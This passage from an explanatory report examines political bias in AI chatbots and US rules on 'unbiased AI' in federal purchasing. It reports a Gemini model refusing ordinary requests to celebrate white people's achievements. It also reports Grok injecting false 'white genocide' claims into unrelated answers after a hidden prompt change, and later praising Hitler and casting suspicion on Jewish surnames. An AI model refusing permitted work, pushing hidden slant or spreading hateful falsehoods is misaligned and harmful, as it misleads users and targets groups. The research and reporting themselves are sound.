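| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This rule removed a question about whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Few Republicans support doing so, so a chatbot that argues against it isn't showing a left lean.

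The writer is right that the Post's headline figures don't describe ordinary conversations. But a 30-word limit explains only why a chatbot gives one side, not why GPT-5.5 chose the left side 24 times and the right side once. Brief answers are common in real use. One commenter on the post also pointed out that a chatbot could mention both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy.

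The writer anticipated that objection and rescored the answers to the mainstream questions, counting any preference for one side. By this stricter measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. GPT-5.5's lean was usually mild, and only 10.5% of its answers took solidly left-wing positions.

The judges in this rescoring were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a weakness. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. If the judges did the same, they may have exaggerated the leftward lean.

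### What ordinary readers saw

Political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford avoided this problem by asking people. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), they put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers, which produced 180,126 judgments. Respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed.

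Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's models came second. Hall reported that in a later run, with models available by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok had the strongest perceived slant and Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable one.

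The results match the Post's for OpenAI and Google, so the word limit and the labels are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Perceptions are also an imperfect measure, since readers may see an accurate answer as slanted if they dislike it. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing topics that depend on values, such as the death penalty. That was sensible, but it means we can't use their results to judge how models handle a factual question like the one about Black applicants.

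A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived in models' answers. Models that received it used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. The instruction probably improved answers about the death penalty, but it could lead models to present a clear finding about hiring discrimination as a matter of opinion.

Company tests can make models look less biased because they measure something different. eWeek's *Anthropic* reported that GPT-5 scored 89% on Anthropic's paired requests, which test whether a model helps both sides equally. A model can do well on that test and still lean left when nobody has specified a side. Hall also objects to companies using their own models as judges, partly because he and his colleagues found that models' ratings of slant often differed from people's.

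Little evidence suggests that the order has changed the general pattern. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, GPT-5.6 had the furthest-left results of any model on an ongoing forced-choice test, while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

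### What a left lean does and doesn't show about DEI

GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers in the Post's test included support for higher taxes on the wealthy and for government health insurance. Neither position is related to the order's definition of DEI, and neither shows how a model will answer questions about race, sex or gender identity. A model whose answers support both policies could still be scrupulous about race and sex, and one whose answers oppose them could still always use the term "transgender girl".

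An average can also hide opposite leans. *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' small overall lean was the net result of extreme views in both directions on different topics. Sakhawat and colleagues likewise argue against placing models on a single left-right scale. In their audit, models with private weights were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. Cultural questions are closer to DEI than tax questions are, but they cover far more than the order's list.

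Röttger and colleagues measured models' stances on individual issues. They combined 3,916 phrasings from real users' requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They ran a large sample of these requests through ten models between late 2024 and mid-2025 and recorded whether each text was for or against the issue.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote almost entirely negative texts about racism and racial discrimination, which hardly anyone would call a bias. It was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion. But its texts on gender diversity and gender-inclusive language were overwhelmingly positive and mentioned no drawbacks, even though Americans are divided about such language. The other nine models, including Grok 3 mini and the Chinese models, behaved very similarly on most issues. The stronger a model's default position was, the harder it was to steer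 the model away from it, so users may have had more trouble getting an essay against gender-inclusive language than one in favor.

This is better evidence for the order's complaint than any general score, because it concerns a subject on the order's list and recurs in different developers' models. It supports the charge of partiality more than the charge of falsehood, since a positive essay on gender-inclusive language can be one-sided without containing factual errors.

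The cause remains uncertain. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may favor same-sex marriage, for example, because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. The LessWrong writer suggests that developers train models hard against bigotry, which often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinions in web text, so the models learn to avoid both. The resulting lean would be an overcorrection, like the refusals to celebrate white people's achievements, but it would still be systematic.

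## Grok and the instruction to be politically incorrect

If training against bigotry can move a model's answers to the left, a developer should also be able to move them to the right. Elon Musk's xAI has tried to keep Grok from giving "woke" answers. In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions twice led it to post about racial conspiracy theories on X.

### What xAI was trying to correct

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, linked Grok's behavior to Musk's desire to avoid anything "woke" and to the use of X posts in its training. Yet Grok's 2024 answer about misgendering and nuclear war was nearly the same as Gemini's, and Jordan Peterson complained to Musk about other "woke" answers. According to TechCentral, Musk replied that xAI had trained Grok on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense".

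Musk had a point, since left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the open training collections that researchers have sorted. But rebuilding a training collection is slow and expensive, so a company that wants quick changes will work on the later stages. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI used training documents to teach the workers who rate Grok's answers to spot "woke ideology". xAI also used the system prompt, which it can change in minutes.

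### South Africa in an answer about baseball

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave them, then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide", the false claim that someone is organizing the extermination of white South Africans, in answers to unrelated questions.

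xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning, someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said violated its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's admission that the person had got around its review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out.

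Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. This fits the company's account, though a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. SpaceDaily noted that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". The change matched his opinions, but xAI didn't name the person responsible. Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View* that the company also never published the altered prompt.

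xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

This incident offers clearer evidence of intent than any of the order's three, because somebody wrote a political instruction and put it into the product. That person presumably wanted Grok to take a certain position on South Africa, but not to raise the subject with baseball fans.

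### The antisemitic posts of July

In June, a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive because it had generated the claim that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that claim. According to The Decoder, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. xAI removed the instruction that day. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quoted an announcement that xAI had begun blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, which amounts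 to an output filter.

A few days later, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported its explanation that an update had introduced outdated code, which made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update went live late on 7 July and lasted 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which of the bot's instructions had caused the trouble, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the three it identified:

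- Grok should tell it like it is and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

The instruction about offending people resembles the line in the published prompt but is worded differently. Willison couldn't find the instruction in the history of prompts that xAI had published, although the company had promised in May to make its prompts public.

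xAI's account deserves some weight because the company tested the instructions instead of guessing. However, it ran the tests itself, and stray code is a more comfortable explanation than a deliberate policy. xAI evidently didn't consider the published line the main cause, because it restored an earlier prompt with similar permission on 15 July.

### How a few words spread

None of the three instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or race. Suppose a football fan insults a referee on X and asks Grok what it thinks. If Grok matches the fan's tone and doesn't worry about causing offense, it will reply with a rude joke, which is probably the kind of reply xAI wanted. If the post is instead an antisemitic remark about somebody's surname, the same instructions call for a reply in that tone. Whoever writes an instruction may have a few typical conversations in mind, but the system prompt applies to every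 conversation.

"Politically incorrect" is also a vague phrase. People use it to describe unwelcome statistics and as a polite name for racist jokes, and a model trained on web text probably associates it with both.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under prompts that xAI had used at different times. Under the 8 July prompt, Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders. Under the 11 July prompt, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were only two. The new instructions that The Decoder described told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, but they weren't about gender. Two answers could differ by chance, but the Times also found a wider shift to the right.

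Kröger and Barkett found that in other models, too, an instruction's effects can spread to topics it doesn't mention. They gave three models system prompts that made them believers in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. They then asked general political questions that didn't mention the theory, and used a statistical test to compare the answers with those given under a neutral prompt. The test detected 185 of 186 altered prompts and wrongly reported a difference in only two of 114 comparisons where the prompt was the same. But the altered prompts told the models to let their values guide their answers, so some of the spread was deliberate. The test also detects harmless differences, such as those a typing error in a prompt can cause.

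Gemini's diversity rule failed in much the same way, by applying to requests that Google hadn't considered. A crude instruction can distort a model's output whether it promotes diversity or opposes political correctness. Grok's failure was more harmful, because praising Hitler and casting suspicion on people with Jewish names is worse than drawing a pope inaccurately. There is no sign that xAI wanted the July result or that Google wanted Gemini's. The May incident is different because someone deliberately inserted the subject, and only its appearance in unrelated answers looks accidental.

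xAI also repaired Grok much faster. It only needed to remove some text, whereas Google's repair took six months. But a prompt that is easy to fix is also easy to break again. Within days of the apology, users found that the new Grok 4 searched the web when they asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025) reported that xAI responded with yet another line, which told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis".

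### Grok's lean in 2026

Grok's answers now lean in different directions on different topics. In The Washington Post's June test, it often gave only left-leaning arguments, but it gave only right-leaning ones on trans rights.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) found a similar exception for gender. Before Sweden's September election, they had six models write Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals, with 77 writing tasks for each. Another model rated every text from −2 (only opposed the proposal) to 2 (only supported it). The table shows average ratings for requests that didn't specify a side.

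| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |

The other models supported both gender proposals, although the two point in opposite political directions. Models often argue for whatever proposal a user asks them to write about, so the gap between Grok and the others is more informative than Grok's rating alone. Of Grok's 74 rated texts on a third legal gender, 37 were against, 25 were neutral and 12 were in favor. Across all the proposals with known party positions, Grok was about equally close to the center-left Social Democrats and the center-right Moderates. The team hadn't finished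 checking the ratings against human judgments.

Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models judge both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries. The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and harsher on those from parties that support LGBT equality, whom Wikipedia's articles favored. Even Grok, one of the judges, rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia.

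*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if it had a more conservative author than Wikipedia's. That was true of only about half the Democrats, because Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left. Grokipedia exaggerated the political distance between politicians instead of simply favoring one party.

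Researchers led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University found a much stronger lean in October 2026, when they asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reported that Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers. Grok was more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, such as accusations of Nazi sympathies.

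Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 races, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), so much of its preference for Republicans seems to depend on what it finds and cites online. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests, which may have contributed to the preference. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend anyone when asked directly.

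Grok seems less biased than its rivals in decisions about individuals, or at least its written reasoning seems to disclose more of what influenced them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but didn't appear in its written reasoning. It found 30 such factors across six other models. Of these, 17 had no reliable effect on Grok 4.1 Fast's decisions, and another 10 appeared in its written reasoning. An employer who read that reasoning would have a better chance of noticing that race or sex had influenced a decision.

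### Whether the order applies to Grok

President Trump signed the order 15 days after the "MechaHitler" posts, but it doesn't mention them. On 28 August 2025, more than 30 groups, including Public Citizen and Common Cause, asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups opposed many of Trump's policies and were using the administration's own rule against a chatbot. The groups argued in Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* that Grok's ideological bias, erratic behavior and tolerance for hate speech made it incompatible with the order.

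The argument is strong on truth-seeking, because antisemitic conspiracy theories are false. Neutrality is more complicated, because the order's words "such as DEI" could cover other dogmas, but the order also lets developers encode partisan judgments that users can readily see. The published line about political incorrectness might therefore pass, though the secret change in May probably wouldn't.

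Senators raised the issue with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, at a U.S. Senate hearing on 10 September (*Senate Hearing 119-284*). Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked whether racist and antisemitic content was acceptable because it wasn't "woke". Kratsios replied that the administration took truth-seeking seriously "no matter what type of bias" was involved. He told Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, that her examples of antisemitism "obviously" weren't truth-seeking and accurate. Edward Markey of Massachusetts quoted a Grok post stating that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. Kratsios responded that models that failed the standard would face restrictions, but that the guidance defining the standard wasn't ready.

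Fifteen days later, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the government, made Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast available to federal agencies for 42 cents each. The GSA (2025) said the offer would last until March 2027. FedScoop reported that xAI's controversies had delayed the deal.

The coalition wrote again in October, describing Kratsios's answers as an official acknowledgment that Grok violated the order (Public Citizen, *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI*, 2025). That overstates his answers, because he condemned the behavior the senators described but never said that Grok as a product failed the test.

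The charge of uneven treatment is still plausible. The order cited Gemini's pictures from 2024 but didn't mention Grok's more recent praise of Hitler. In the administration's defense, the July posts came from an older model than the ones the government bought, and the budget office didn't issue its rules until December, after the purchase. The October letter also doesn't name any model that the government had rejected for left-wing bias, and such a case would be the best proof of a double standard.

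The coalition had a stronger case when it asked the budget office to say publicly whether anyone had evaluated Grok against the order, and to publish any safety tests. At a House hearing in January 2026, Kratsios said he was "not personally involved" in the decision to buy Grok, according to Tech Policy Press. In February the coalition wrote a third time, repeating that Grok's behavior contradicted the order.

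## How the charge of DEI bias becomes a contract term

Agencies were already buying chatbots when Kratsios told senators in September 2025 that the guidance on the order wasn't ready. In August the GSA had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main catalog for government buyers, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Gemini was the source of at least two of the three incidents described in the order. Josh Gruenbaum, who headed the agency's purchasing arm, promised a focus on models with "freedom from ideological bias", but nobody had yet settled how a vendor could demonstrate that.

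### What the budget office asks for

Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He gave agencies three months to write the order's two principles into their purchasing policies. He copied the neutrality principle almost word for word but left out "such as DEI", so models must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas" in general. The phrase remains in the order, but a contract that follows the memo need not single out DEI.

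Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

- An acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model.
- A model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and some test scores.
- Tutorials or guides for users.
- A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough.

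A vendor could supply all four without showing that its model is neutral. An agency that wants more assurance may ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", the paired-prompt method. He advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

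The memo covers nearly any language model an agency buys, but not national security systems or models under a free open-source license. For image generators, agencies should follow the guidance on documents "where practicable". Vought also told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material", meaning that a vendor's eligibility and payment depend on them. An agency could then terminate a contract if the vendor refused to correct a violation, but not over one bad answer alone.

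### How the GSA's clause lost its neutrality rule

The GSA spent much of 2026 drafting its own contract clause, 552.239-7001. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored what Vought had dropped by prohibiting the manipulation of responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also omitted the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see, so disclosure would no longer have excused a partisan model.

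The June draft removed the reference to DEI again but was stricter in other ways. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft had required only "commercial efforts". Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes a new list of places where contractors must not embed partisan judgments, including training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

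The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, objected that the rules on unbiased AI were "not feasible to implement". Its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) argued that no engineer can turn words like "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into measures that always stop users from getting slanted answers. Many contractors also sell software built on another company's model, which they can't retrain. The government planned to judge models with its own tests and reveal the methods only if it acted against a contractor, so companies wouldn't know what standard to build toward.

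These are strong objections to a duty to guarantee neutrality. BSA also argued that the clause contradicted itself, because it required contractors to reduce bias but apparently forbade them to filter outputs. This argument is less convincing, because the draft prohibited intentional partisan judgments, and a filter that treats both sides alike isn't one. BSA asked the GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticized the draft.

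On 28 September 2026, the GSA dropped the neutrality rule and the ban on partisan system prompts from the final version of the clause, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The table shows how the wording changed.

| Text | What it requires on ideology | How strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Agencies may buy only models developed this way |
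| M-26-04, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" | Agencies must address it in contracts |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same, with DEI named again | "Commercial efforts" |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The same, without DEI, plus a list of prohibited methods | Contractors must "ensure" it |
| GSA clause, September 2026 | Nothing on neutrality, only accuracy and objectivity | "Reasonable efforts" |

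The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations. The deviation serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rule, which will follow another round of public comment.

Parts of the earlier drafts survive. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. On request, they must also supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles", although *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) notes that the clause no longer lists those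 principles. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, who thought the changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement had been.

M-26-04 still applies, however, so an agency that buys through the GSA may have to add neutrality terms of its own.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon wrote neutrality into its contract terms. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who oversees its contracting policy, sent purchasing officials a memo with three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates are a form for choosing which documents to request, wording for inviting bids, and wording for the contract itself.

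MeriTalk reported that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. The principles apply to subcontractors that help provide the model, and compliance is a material term. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let officials adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase, so two offices could buy the same chatbot on different terms.

### The order's three incidents under these terms

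Suppose an agency had been about to buy Gemini in February 2024, with today's terms in force.

The four minimum documents probably would not have revealed the problem with the pictures of popes and Founding Fathers. A system card might have mentioned that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that sounds harmless. The system prompt might not have helped either. If Solana's sources are right, Google used its diversity instructions to train the rewriting model, so Gemini's own prompt may not have contained them. Asking Google about training steps that affect factual accuracy would have been more useful. The surest method would have been to request pictures of popes, Vikings and Founding Fathers twenty times each and count the results.

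Google's pictures would probably violate the truth-seeking principle, which requires models to prioritize historical accuracy. Google could argue that the principles cover language models, not image generators, but the rewriting model that apparently caused the fault was a language model. Disclosing the diversity instructions wouldn't excuse the pictures, because the exception for judgments that users can readily see applies only to the neutrality principle. Google would probably have kept a Pentagon contract anyway, because the threat of termination is for vendors that refuse to fix a fault, and Google stopped generating pictures of people within days of the complaints.

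Prompt pairs can detect faults like the refusal to celebrate white people's achievements. Vought's example mentions only political topics, so the agency would have to add pairs that name racial groups. It would also have to run them repeatedly. If a chatbot refused 30% of requests about white people, testers would see no refusals in five attempts about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but in twenty attempts less than 0.1% of the time. A list of blocked outputs would help less, because it might include "hate speech" without revealing that the model had learned to treat praise of white people as hate speech.

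Whether this refusal is a violation depends on which text applies. The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race, so its version of the neutrality principle covers the refusal fairly directly. Under M-26-04's wording, an official would have to argue that the refusal served some dogma, and Gemini's remark about the media favoring white people would be weak support for that. The refusal probably wouldn't breach the GSA's final clause, since refusing to draw a picture isn't inaccurate.

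The March draft would have been the easiest to apply, because it stated that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of a company's discretionary policies. The GSA removed that term in June after contractors objected to its effect on safety measures. If Google had written a rule requiring the refusal and shown it to users, that might satisfy the part of the neutrality principle about developers' intentions, but the part about manipulated responses has no exception for disclosed rules. Disclosing the system prompt would also be no defense if the refusal came from fine-tuning, because the prompt would not mention it.

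Gemini's answer about misgendering and nuclear war would have been the hardest to predict. The order lets vendors submit a model's specifications, but ChatGPT answered "no", contrary to the example in OpenAI's Model Spec. A tester would have to think of such dilemmas in advance, ask each one many times, and allow room for an explanation in the answer.

The answer doesn't clearly violate the truth-seeking principle, because the user asked for a moral judgment, not a fact. An official could call an absolute rule against misgendering an ideological dogma. Google could reply that the order permits judgments prompted by the user, as this one was. But that defense covers only what developers encode on purpose, so the dispute would depend on whether an unplanned habit can "manipulate" a response. Google may have had no instruction about misgendering to disclose. The answer also shouldn't count as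 unsolicited ideological content in the GSA's tests, since the user had raised the subject.

All these terms fit Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 better, because nobody had asked for those replies and someone had put the instruction behind them where users couldn't see it.

### What reading a system prompt can and can't show

*Prompt Governance?* reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory results. In some experiments, instructions reduced unsafe or biased outputs. In others, models stopped following instructions in long conversations, behaved differently when the order of the instructions changed, or followed low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones.

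A finished product may also contain instructions from the model's developer, the company that built the software and the agency itself. None of the three necessarily sees all the instructions. A prompt can also change after the agency has read it. M-26-04 doesn't call for vendors to provide a history of these changes, though such a history would have mattered with Grok.

*Prompt Governance?* criticizes the memo for listing system prompts among the documents an agency may request but not under model evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI connects the two by giving model evaluators the system prompt. The criticism is fair, but an American agency can get much the same result by requesting both the prompt and the prompt-pair results. The memo's minimum documents are a bigger weakness, because system cards usually leave out the system prompt. An agency that requests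 only the minimum may not see the prompt or any evidence of its effects.

### A vague standard and a powerful customer

Civil-liberties groups worry more about who decides what is neutral than about the cost of compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups warned that undefined standards and government-designed tests would let an administration punish models it disliked (EPIC, 2026). ACT (2026), a technology trade group, also feared that agencies could end contracts arbitrarily. The final GSA clause partly addresses this complaint, since "accuracy" is easier to test than "neutrality". But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that she still didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and that it could be code for rejecting whatever content officials decided was ideological.

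The government has a good defense of the terms it sets for its own purchases, since every customer chooses what to buy and an agency has reason to want a chatbot that doesn't argue for a political party. Companies that object can sell elsewhere. The terms also mostly require companies to provide information. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) pointed out that Vought's memo bars no particular model.

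The constitutional objection is viewpoint discrimination, which means penalizing speech because of the opinion it expresses. The First Amendment generally forbids this, but the Supreme Court gives the government more freedom when it is paying. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government fund family-planning clinics on condition that the funded projects didn't counsel abortion. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that requirement controlled what the groups said outside the funded program.

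By this reasoning, the government has a strong case when it sets terms for the version of a chatbot that its employees use. Its case is weaker if a company has to retrain the model it sells to everyone. The order's neutrality principle could require that, because it restricts what developers encode in a model. But M-26-04 treats extra instructions and filters for a particular customer as relevant evidence, so a company could sell agencies a specially configured version and leave its public chatbot alone. Naming DEI also weakens the government's case, since a rule against one side's ideas looks more like viewpoint discrimination than a rule against all dogmas. Removing the mention of DEI helps, though the order's title still includes "Woke AI".

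Even lawful terms can affect the models that everyone uses, because keeping a separate version for the government costs money. Crowell & Moring noted that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its rules can change how companies design products. In April, EFF (2026) and other groups accused the administration of trying to "weaponize the federal procurement process" to influence AI companies' development decisions.

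*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) counts the administration's pressure to remove DEI instructions among political attempts to control AI, and discusses it alongside Chinese rules that require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The comparison is limited because China's rules bind companies that offer chatbots to the public, while an American company can refuse a federal contract and keep its other customers. But the mechanism in both cases is fine-tuning, which can install an official slant as well as remove an existing one.

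### Enforcement so far

No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model violated the Unbiased AI Principles, and no court is known to have ruled on them. A lawsuit does challenge Executive Order 14398, the subject of Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* (2026). But that order prohibits "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by contractors, so it applies to companies' conduct rather than their models' outputs.

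The government's harshest action against an AI company it called "woke" arose from a dispute over military use, not from anything the company's models had written about race or sex. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Trump called it a radical-left, woke company and told agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American press reports. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security. The dispute supports the critics' fear that officials can stretch the word "woke" to cover a company that defies them for other reasons.

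### The same charge against Colorado

On the day Vought issued his memo, Trump signed another order, which charged that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. The 2024 law would have required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. A company could produce false results if it tried to avoid unequal ones by adjusting accurate predictions until every group scored the same. But reasonable care doesn't necessarily require equal results, and when a model rates identical résumés differently because of the applicant's name, removing the gap makes its answers more accurate. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027, that relies mainly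 on telling people when AI has influenced a decision about them.
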